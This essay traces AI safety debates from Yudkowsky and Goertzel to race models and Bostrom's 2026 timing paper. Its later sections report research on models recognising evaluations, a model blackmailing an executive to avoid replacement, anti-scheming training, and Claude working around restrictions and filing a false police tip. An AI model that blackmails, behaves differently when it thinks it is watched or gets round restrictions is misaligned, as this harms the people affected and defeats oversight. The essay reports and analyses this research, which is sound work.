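- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow.
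- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got the banana.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the present Fred.

Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as the number of people who held them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. If the predictions were too chaotic, a young AI would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

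Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure. Its first job would be to work out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be another AI, a set of laws or nothing at all. The programmers would therefore only have to get enough right for that question to make sense. He was still far from that point. He revised part of the theory within two days of writing it and warned that he might scrap it all in 2005. He also thought choosing the goal was easier than building an AI that could pursue any chosen goal without wiping out humanity.

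### Why the programmers should not choose

Yudkowsky objected to the alternative of having programmers write down good moral principles for the AI. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that followed ten principles would ignore everything they left out. For example, it might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. A fixed list would also stop moral progress. If programmers in 1800 had built their principles into an all-powerful machine, nobody could have corrected those principles since.

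His other argument was about fairness. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to build a Friendly AI and afraid of getting it wrong, and asked what advice he would give them. Telling them to adopt his values would be as useless as their telling him to follow the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other to distrust its present opinions and extrapolate what everyone would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky concluded that he should take this advice himself. He also hoped that a procedure that favoured no one would give people no reason to fight over who launched first.

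Yudkowsky admitted that handing the decision to humanity is still a decision. The programmers would still define what it means to "want" something, and they would not have to ask anybody. He wrote that in ordinary life, nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He thought different precautions applied to a superintelligence, but people have more reason to insist on being asked when they can't vote to undo the result.

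The procedure could also produce a horrible outcome. If 80% of humanity were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility", and his only safeguard was a person who could veto the outcome. He would not use a bill of rights to rule it out, because he expected to get at least three out of every ten rights wrong.

### The Last Judge

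Yudkowsky suggested that before the irrevocable step, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, a person known for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The Judge would look at the future the AI predicted and answer with a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. Neither the Judge nor the programmers could adjust the outcome.

After a veto, the team could try another definition of what humanity wants, but Yudkowsky would allow only about three attempts. He did not want the programmers to keep going until they found a future that suited them, and choosing among three futures gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence. The limit also lowers the chance of approving a bad design. If all the team's designs are bad and the Judge independently mistakes each one for a good one with 10% probability, the chance that one gets through is 27% after three attempts and 81% after sixteen.

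A Judge could detect a plain disaster, such as a solar system covered with tiny smiling faces or a world in which a majority had enslaved everyone else, but subtler cases would be much harder. Yudkowsky was certain that something about even a good future would horrify people today, in the way that much of modern America would have horrified Americans in 1800, including most abolitionists. He imagined a Judge seeing parents weep because their infants had gone off to become strange new minds, reading wise philosophical justifications for it, and having to decide whether it was a mistake or moral progress. He expected to get some questions of this kind wrong himself.

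The Judge would also see only what the AI predicted. If the AI had the wrong goals and understood what the Judge was for, it could show a pleasant future and then build a different one. An honest AI could still predict badly. The Judge can therefore test whether a goal would lead to an acceptable future, but not whether the AI has that goal.

Yudkowsky's more general rule was to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". Under this rule, the programmers should not launch until they had verified that the AI was significantly better than they were at checking whether a Friendly AI works. They might test this by hiding known errors in a design and counting how many the AI found, but they could hide only errors they had thought of. Yudkowsky was not sure whether his finished theory would require a Last Judge.

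He added that until the last step, someone could always say no and humanity would be "no worse off than before", though this is true only if nobody else is about to launch.

### Legg's objection

The AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, pressed this point in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that people who tried to solve safety without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's), so a team that solved safety first would finish after a rival. Yudkowsky's group was small, and it had chosen a harder problem than its rivals and allowed itself fewer methods. Legg wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whoever built it, and preferred a machine that would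 "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that arriving sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome, and that leaving out safety does not help anyone reach a safe AI faster. Yudkowsky agreed. He told Legg that doing the right thing "is the AI", so safety was not a module to add to a finished system. He thought builders could not see the problem properly until they stopped thinking about their rivals and the time pressure.

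Legg correctly answered, in Yudkowsky's own terms, that "if somebody else launches the first AGI, it kills you just the same." Yudkowsky had learned that a clever argument for haste does not protect anyone, but the same is true of a clever argument for waiting.

Legg and Nesov disagreed about whether partial safety is worth anything. Legg assumed that more precautions make survival more likely. Nesov compared safety to a 150-bit key. If someone has the first 100 bits, finding ten more at the last minute is useless because the lock still won't open. Yet Nesov also said that if a team had good grounds for giving its design a 1% chance of success, it should launch when doom was otherwise 99.9% certain. Yudkowsky liked this comment so much that he wondered who was "channeling" him. The comment fits badly with Yudkowsky's own statement that he should not step forward until he knew "positively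 that the ground is safe". But it makes his rule more sensible, since a builder may then accept poor odds in an emergency, provided there are good grounds for the estimate.

A commenter called Yvain suggested a compromise in which a careful team would keep working on safety until the last moment at which it could still beat its rivals. This works only if the team knows when that moment is. Yudkowsky thought he had more time than Yvain supposed, because anyone able enough to build an AGI would probably also see the danger and stop. He thought there was "an upper bound" on how clever a person could be and still make the mistake of going ahead. His evidence was a single case, his own decision to stop in 2002. Another commenter, William Quixote, objected that able people may care less about other people's lives, or work for institutions that push them on. The large companies that now lead the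 field support Quixote's objection, since they continue to build stronger models without anything like the knowledge Yudkowsky wanted.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this kind of dispute into a mathematical model. (Carl Shulman had joined the 2008 discussion too. He wrote that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival can be right, but that people apply the argument in a biased way.) In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

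score = c − s

The winner's AI then turns out well with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in 2013, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such win is worth s × e to it. But it also makes the wins it would have had anyway more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The two effects balance when

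s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. In the paper's other two cases, each team knows its own capability, or every team knows everyone's. The formulas give these risks of disaster at e = 1:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Number of teams | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
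| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

When μ is 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. At higher values of μ, skipping precautions helps less and the race is safer. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

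Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities can increase the risk. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability is more careful. But the risk is not always higher when teams know about each other than when they know only about themselves. With two teams, e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

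The model supports Legg's prediction. With five teams, μ and e both at 1, and no team knowing its own capability or the others', each team chooses a safety level of 0.2. If one team follows Legg's policy of being somewhat safer than the others and chooses 0.37 while the other four stay at 0.2, it wins 8% of the time and raises humanity's chance of a good outcome from 20% to 21.3%. If it instead insists on complete safety, it wins only about once in 16,000 races and barely improves that chance.

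But Armstrong and colleagues build in Legg's assumption that each added precaution makes the AI somewhat safer. If safety works like Nesov's key, a level of 0.37 is no better than 0.2, and only the team that almost never wins could save anyone. How much is lost by refusing to compromise also depends on the technology. If μ is 4 and the rivals still stay at 0.2, complete safety raises humanity's chance by 5.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the 5.4 points from the best compromise.

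Reducing enmity improves safety far more than either policy does. In the five-team race with μ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, every team takes full precautions once enmity (e) falls to 0.2. Yudkowsky's plan to give nobody a motive to fight over the AI's goals might therefore have been more useful than his refusal to race, if other teams had believed in it. The model doesn't include the option of stopping the race, because some team always wins.

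### What a proof would prove

Samantha Atkins, who had opposed Leitl's bombing plan in 2000, asked in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* whether a human being could ever be 100% certain that an AI would not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky replied that he was not asking for certainty. He wanted a precise definition of friendliness and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI would be friendly when it started, assuming its chips worked correctly. He also wanted a formal theory of how the AI would reason about changing itself, including the condition it would try to prove before each change. He could imagine meeting this standard and surviving, "but not anything short of that."

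The rule is this strict because a self-improving AI changes itself many times. If each change has a 99.9% chance of leaving its goals intact, and nothing corrects the failures, the goals have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand changes. A proof that covers every change avoids this decay.

If a complete proof turns out to be too difficult, a team could prove some limits on what the AI can do, then use experiments to estimate how likely it is to stay friendly within them. This is much better than guessing, but the estimate has to hold for later versions that nobody has tested. The 37% figure may be too pessimistic, because an AI that is still mostly friendly could find and repair its own faults. The team would also have to estimate whether the AI would repair them before they grew worse.

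One objection is that technology does not develop this way. Nobody proved that the first aeroplane or the first space rocket was safe, and they weren't. A commenter, Alex U, thought Yudkowsky's reasoning could have delayed even the water wheel. This is a good objection for ordinary machines, since engineers can study a crash and build a better aeroplane, but it is weak for a machine that might kill all the engineers the first time it fails.

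A more serious difficulty is that a proof applies only to a mathematical description of the world. When cryptographers call a system provably secure, they mean that nobody can break it under stated assumptions, and an attacker may find a way around the assumptions. In the same way, a flawless proof that an AI will keep a badly defined goal guarantees the wrong outcome. Yudkowsky saw this danger, which is why he put precision before formality, and warned against people who label something they do not understand and then reason about the label. But no proof can show that the definition captures what people mean by "friendly". (Goertzel rejected the demand for proof altogether.)

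Outsiders could help most here, by examining a finished design before launch. A team that has worked together for years may share a blind spot, and the commenter Lara Foster asked how Yudkowsky would know that his experts were not yes-men. Unlike the Last Judge, examiners could check both the definition and the machinery. But news that a powerful AI was nearly finished would attract spies and governments, and one of them might steal it and launch it without the safeguards. Secrecy avoids that risk, but then everyone else has to trust the builders.

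The delay matters less. If the risk of other catastrophes is 5% a year, a three-month examination reduces the team's chance of success by about 1.3% in relative terms. A team with a 90% chance should accept the delay if the examination would raise that chance to 91.2%. Examiners who followed the work from the start could finish sooner.

### From one builder to everyone

In 2008 the rule bound only builders who accepted it, and Yudkowsky hoped that the capable ones would. He later gave up this hope. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. A year later, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't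 Enough*, he wrote "We are not ready". He had told himself the same thing in 2002, but now he was speaking for humanity and wanted governments to enforce the conclusion.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the full case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title they write that they do not mean "as hyperbole". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their case as saying that the big AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* replies that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers a chain of thought experiments instead. This reply puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to forbid a launch, whereas Yudkowsky's rule puts it on whoever wants to go ahead.

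Clara Collier makes a more precise objection in a comment quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She points out that the book aims to show that no current plan can work, while its arguments explain "why current techniques will necessarily fail, not why they might". She would agree with a book that claimed only an unacceptably high chance of disaster. In her harsher review, *More Was Possible*, she writes that both men are "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that they do not revise their opinions in response to new evidence. Yudkowsky had admitted to the same fault in 2008, when he explained why it had taken him six years to stop.

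Collier is right that "will fail" is much harder to show than "might fail". The difference hardly matters for a single team deciding whether to launch, since Yudkowsky's rule tells the team to wait if it cannot rule out a serious chance of failure. It matters much more for a worldwide halt. Suppose the risk of other catastrophes is 1% a year. If present techniques have only a 1% chance of working, a ten-year halt is worthwhile if it raises that chance to 1.1%. If they have an 80% chance, the halt has to raise it above 88%, and researchers would have to make that much progress without being able to study stronger systems.

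## Goertzel's plan to learn from weaker systems first (2002–2012)

Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could learn to make AI safe without building AIs to study. In 2002 he was designing Novamente, a system he hoped would become a seed AI, and he argued about its values with Yudkowsky on SL4 and in person. Yudkowsky was trying to work out the right goal system in advance, but Goertzel thought nobody yet knew enough to do that.

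### Which values would last

In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) asked which values would survive as an AI repeatedly rewrote itself. He guessed that abstract values would last longest. He pictured a mind's values as a hierarchy in which general values control more specific ones, and he thought complex systems tend to settle into this structure. For example, nearly all humans value human life, but different cultures derive opposite rules about capital punishment from that value.

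*Creating Friendly AI* put friendliness to humans at the top of the goal hierarchy and derived every other goal from it. Goertzel thought this order was backwards. He considered "Be good to humans" a concrete rule, and an unnatural one for a mind nothing like a human's, so he expected self-modification to overturn it. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with this goal would change itself only in ways it expected to make it friendlier. Goertzel thought this was extremely likely to fail, but he admitted that no existing science could settle the matter and that his own model of the mind was only a hypothesis.

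Goertzel divided the values he wanted an AI to have into those that were easy to program and those that were hard. The easy ones included creating new patterns and keeping a diverse stock of them. A program can measure these mathematically, so he could wire them to Novamente's "PleasureNode", a rough counterpart of the brain's pleasure signals. Valuing life and other beings' happiness was hard, because a young AI has no concept of happiness that programmers could connect to the reward. By the time it had formed one, its mind might be too complicated to alter safely. Goertzel preferred to teach these values by rewarding the AI when it was among happy people. Today's companies do something similar. A language model first learns the concept of happiness from text, and further training then rewards it for behaving well.

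The values Goertzel expected to last are the ones that depend least on people. An AI could go on creating new and diverse patterns forever with no humans around. Goertzel (2004) recognised this problem in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He concluded that humanity would probably not survive under a principle of maximising happiness and growth, because humans are far from maximally happy and "basically begging to be transcended". He therefore added choice as a third value, but it had to be weighed against the other two. Where two beings' wishes conflicted, he sided with the one whose choice would bring more happiness and growth to the universe. A superintelligence would presumably win most such conflicts with a human. So even if Goertzel was right about which values would survive repeated revision, those values might not protect people.

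### Readiness as something to measure

Goertzel called it "anybody's guess" whether an AI would keep its original values once it had improved itself beyond human understanding. He thought definite claims about how to build a moral AI would be premature until researchers could experiment on moderately intelligent systems that were still below human level.

Goertzel's team had already found that it had to give its early prototypes the goal of keeping themselves healthy. In theory, he thought, an AI could do without self-preservation as a basic value, because it would look after itself in order to help others. But a young system has to avoid using up all its memory from the start, before it can work out why running out would be bad for the universe. Goertzel thought it might be possible to remove the goal later, but that they would only find out through experience.

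On this approach, whether an AI is ready to launch is a question for experiments. Suppose a team wants a 90% chance that its AI's values will survive 1,000 rounds of self-modification. If p is the chance of failure in each round, it can be at most

p = 1 − 0.9^(1/1000) ≈ 0.000105

or about one in 9,500. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would have to watch about 28,000 rounds without a single failure. That may be feasible with a small, fast program. But the calculation assumes that the team can recognise a failure and that later rounds are no riskier than the ones it watched. An AI that has become much more intelligent in between might break the second assumption.

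Goertzel never said how many experiments would be enough, or what results they would have to produce. Yudkowsky's plan for staged safeguards at least included conditions that an AI had to meet before it gained particular abilities.

### The Scary Idea

By 2010 Goertzel was working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. SIAI had helped fund it in 2008, and he had held the title of SIAI's Director of Research for a time. Then people influenced by SIAI began writing on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody. One compared going ahead without being 100% sure of safety to committing the Holocaust.

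He replied that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. The Scary Idea was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety, or something close to one, is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI might do so, but he objected to "highly likely". He could find no clear argument for it, so he put one together from four premises.

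One premise was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with others. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), one commenter went further and argued that a clever AI would want to cooperate with humans because the gains could continue forever. Another cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. Vladimir Nesov replied that this principle compares trading with people to ignoring them, whereas an AI could also turn them into something more useful. His reply is a good answer to anyone who relies on trade for protection. Goertzel's better objection to the premise was that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He meant to build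 one with a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, and to bring it up among people.

Whether that would be close enough depends on the next premise, that human values are fragile, so an AI with only roughly human values may soon lose all respect for them. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, because they have changed throughout history and take many forms. The best reply is in his own 2002 essay, where he wrote that moral codes vary enormously even among people with the same biology, so nobody should expect an AI built on different principles to share any of them spontaneously. The robustness of values among humans is therefore little evidence that they would survive in a machine that gets them slightly wrong. SIAI had no measurements either, and could not say how large an error would be fatal.

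Goertzel's plan depends most on his answer to the third premise, which is that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level and that humans would have little hope of stopping it. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AGI had "very obviously demonstrated" the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He also expected progress towards that level to be somewhat gradual. If he was right, researchers can safely experiment on weaker systems. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2001 that a takeoff would come well before an AI had a human amount of intelligence, in which case an experiment might itself start one. The evidence so far supports Goertzel, since companies have trained increasingly strong general systems for years and none has taken off. But Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, expected the step from human-level AI to a Singularity to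 take significantly less than 16 years, so researchers might not have long to study the most informative systems.

The last premise was that a hard takeoff would probably go badly unless the AI was provably friendly. Goertzel had no strong opinion about the odds. He thought they depended on features of the AI that experiments would identify over the coming decades. He also doubted that anyone could prove the safety of an AI efficient enough to run on a real computer. He was more worried that malicious people would misuse early AGIs. In 2015 he still complained that people treated arguments that the worst outcomes were possible as if they showed those outcomes were likely.

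Goertzel was right that SIAI had published nothing to justify the strong version of the Scary Idea. If disaster requires both a hard takeoff and a bad result, and "highly likely" means 90%, each step must be about 95% likely. But if each step has a 50% chance, the risk is still 25%, which is a good reason to wait if waiting can reduce it. Goertzel answered that people would also die because of the delay. He suggested that anyone who avoids building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure her diseases. This returned the dispute to where Yudkowsky and den Otter had left it, comparing the risk of launching with the harm from delay.

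Goertzel proposed instead that researchers first build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' helpers. They would study how these systems think and behave, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then "collectively" decide whether to build an AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause, or build an AI to watch over everyone.

### What SIAI conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, who became SIAI's executive director after the post appeared, took up the argument with Goertzel in an exchange of letters, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon of SIAI had told his students in 2010 that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she cited the odds that a random mind would do so. When he answered that, she said the risk was at least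 not zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had had much the same conversation with five other people from SIAI. He wanted the institute to withdraw the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit it was an intuition.

Muehlhauser stated publicly that the view was common at SIAI and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the reasoning. This conceded Goertzel's main complaint, but the lack of such an argument that harm was almost certain did not show that OpenCog was unlikely to cause it.

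They also disagreed about whether a superintelligence could have a stupid goal, such as rearranging all matter into images of Mickey Mouse. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which ultimate goals it can have. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel instead proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice. He expected a superintelligence built only to calculate digits of pi to end up with a less idiotic goal. A commenter pointed out that plenty of intelligent people already devote themselves to pi.

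Muehlhauser thought an AI would protect its goals, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. He added that a superhuman AI would find ways around any hard-wired rules that blocked its goal. Goertzel replied that describing such a mind as optimising for something might be as naive as a dog describing humans in terms of eating and mating. That may be true, but then humans cannot predict that its goals will be good either. If intelligence makes an AI drop stupid goals, it might also make the AI drop friendly ones. Goertzel needed the AI's goals to change in ways that suit people, and he had only an intuition that they would. He more or less admitted this when he wrote that he could fully defend only the claim that OpenCog "might turn out benevolent if raised properly".

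Goertzel ended by observing that in a democracy, a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He was right, and this burden of proof suits most inventions, because their failures harm few people. But when a launch could kill everyone, it means the most optimistic team decides for all, an effect Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues later described.

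### The AI Nanny

Goertzel had been considering a cautious alternative since 2004, when he called it "AI Big Brother" or a "Singularity Steward". *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) developed the idea into an AI that would watch over humanity and hold back the Singularity until people understood it better. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), followed.

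The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its programmed goals would include:

- keeping those goals, and not changing its own intelligence rapidly;
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job;
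- avoiding actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- listening to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals;
- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel found the idea of a Nanny "odious", but compared it to government, which he also disliked but thought necessary. He argued that nobody can halt technology, that smaller and smaller groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that humans will be less and less able to keep watch. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably brings about a good Singularity.

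But switching on the Nanny is itself a launch. It would control the robots, resist changes to its goals, and prevent anything that threatened its work, possibly including an off switch. Goertzel imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw soon after the start, too late to undo the mistake, and his whole answer was "Oops." He also wanted people to get a feel for the system before giving it much power, so the Nanny would need its own readiness test.

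According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel answered that the Nanny would not redesign itself radically, so nobody would have to work out how its goals could survive such a change. If the Nanny obeyed this restriction, its programmers would avoid a real problem, but they would still have to define what a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. That is close to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, an idea Goertzel had called "incredibly infeasible". *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's Nanny would still be a superintelligence and hard to control, and looks for a simpler, more human-like guardian.

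The case for a Nanny can use the same break-even reasoning as the case for waiting. Suppose the yearly risk of some other catastrophe is 1%. Humanity would have a 13% chance of getting through 200 years without protection, so even a Nanny with a 14% chance of working as intended would be better. But if researchers could learn what they need in 30 years, the chance of getting through unprotected would be 74%, and the Nanny would have to be at least that reliable. Goertzel chose 200 years for convenience, but the choice greatly affects how attractive the Nanny looks.

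The handover is also risky because the Nanny would give up power at a fixed deadline, whether or not the hard problems had been solved, and its instructions don't require its more intelligent successor to be safe. Goertzel suggested that if the problems were still unsolved after 200 years, people could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up power. That would work only if the Nanny had not already handed power to something else. If people solved the problems after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he thought was tolerable in exchange for a safe and pleasant life.

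A Nanny would also limit the experiments Goertzel's plan relies on. Researchers could study systems weaker than the Nanny for two centuries, but it would presumably stop them from building anything stronger, because that could threaten its control. After those two centuries, they would know a lot about weak systems but would have no experience with the kind they meant to launch.

### Who would approve a takeoff

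Goertzel gave several answers to the question of who should decide. In 2004 he said that a small group could build AGI and change the world even if most people had mixed or negative feelings about it. He counted this as a practical advantage over improving human nature through genetic engineering, which would need the cooperation of people who think it a bad idea. In the cautious version of his plan, AGIs "together with selected humans" would pursue the research slowly, and a Steward would guide humanity towards a Singularity or away from it. He did not say who would select the humans. By 2010 he wanted humanity to decide collectively. A year later he could imagine either one party installing a Nanny without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments cooperating. He thought an open, international and democratic project would make the developers less likely to hide an override that made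 the Nanny obey only them.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) defends openness at more length. Goertzel and Joel Pitt distrusted elite groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They argued that outsiders can find errors in published code, while a secret project may lose control of its work to a defector, a thief or an invading force. They admitted that terrorists could copy an open project, but argued that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous technical knowledge already in print because people who join such groups can seldom turn it into working systems. That protection weakens if AI can supply the skill they lack.

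Goertzel and Joel Pitt wanted people with opposed views to choose the AI's goals by working through possible futures together, a method that had helped in the negotiations to end apartheid. The goals would blend these views so that everyone recognised enough of their own position in them. They thought people should do this themselves, with help from the Internet, instead of leaving it to a program as Yudkowsky proposed. They also wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly and involve many people, and the AI to be strongly motivated to consult others before changing itself.

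But nobody can veto a takeoff if the code is open, because anyone with a copy and enough computers could skip the consultation and start one. Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were very unlikely to ban AGI, partly because no test could separate it from useful, specialised AI, and partly because other countries could hide violations. They were writing before AI depended on enormous data centres. Limits on computing power, such as those Yudkowsky's institute now proposes, avoid the problem of defining AGI and are easier to check. Publishing a finished system would undermine such limits, because running an AI takes much less computing power than training it.

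### Whether good behaviour in tests carries over to use

The early systems Goertzel wanted to study now exist, and researchers have tested many of them. His plan requires that a system's behaviour in tests predict its behaviour in use, which is doubtful if the system can tell when it is being tested.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, it would correctly pick the test 83% of the time. Humans scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of an AI carrying out tasks than on ordinary conversations.

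Recognising a test is harmful only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test.

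With those two rates, a model that recognised 90% of its tests would commit blackmail in about 11% of them (0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1%), about a fifth of the rate when it believes the situation is real. The scenario was contrived to leave the model few other options, and the researchers knew of no such blackmail in actual use, so the 55% figure does not predict how often it would happen there. The runs in which the model suspected a test may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not establish that the suspicion caused the lower rate.

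*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the cause. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then tested them on 26 evaluations unlike the training. Covert misbehaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Taken alone, this is what Goertzel hoped for, since the good behaviour extended to unfamiliar situations. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced the misbehaviour, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. The models in all three studies are now old, and newer ones are probably better at spotting tests.

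Tests can also have real consequences. On 9 October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live Internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

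Goertzel could reasonably count this as a success for his method. By Anthropic's account the actions did little harm, and the company changed how it runs its tests. But the two-month delay is longer than many versions of a hard takeoff would last. Muehlhauser had also predicted that superhuman AIs would work around restrictions, and Claude, a far weaker system, did so.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

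Even if weak systems always behaved well, strong ones might not. A system that cannot copy itself, deceive its testers or survive without their help has little opportunity to misbehave, whatever its goals, so its good behaviour may reflect only a lack of ability. The evidence on test recognition adds to this concern, because a more capable system can give its testers a more misleading picture.

Goertzel's own remarks support the objection. When Muehlhauser asked him in 2012 about a superintelligence with a Mickey Mouse goal, he replied that he did not feel confident asserting anything about a system vastly more intelligent than himself. But his plan requires a theory based on artificial toddlers to hold for such systems too. If nobody can predict what they would do, the theory cannot be used to predict it either.

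But the alternative, reasoning about strong systems without studying any, also has a poor record. Yudkowsky worked out designs in advance and later concluded that they would have been fatal. Experiments have at least revealed that models detect tests and behave differently during them. This gives researchers a specific problem to correct, though experiments are less useful for showing that there are no other problems.

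Researchers can also test whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Before training each new generation of models, they could write down how they expect it to behave, then compare that forecast with its behaviour in use. If the forecasts got worse as the models got stronger, that would be a reason to stop. If the forecasts stayed accurate, confidence would still grow slowly, because there are few generations to learn from. Even after ten correct forecasts in a row, the chance that the next one is wrong could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. That figure also assumes that the next system differs from its predecessor no more than earlier ones did, which is least likely to hold for the first system able to escape its makers' control.

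## Bostrom's models of the best launch date for people now alive (2026)

Goertzel had objected that delaying AI would lead to deaths, including his grandmother's. In his February 2026 working paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom calculated how much risk would be worth taking to save people like her. The paper counts only people alive now, whereas his 2003 calculation counted everyone who might ever live and favoured enormous delays for small gains in safety. For many of the inputs he tried in the new paper, it is best to launch within a few years, and for some, immediately.

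### Surgery and roulette

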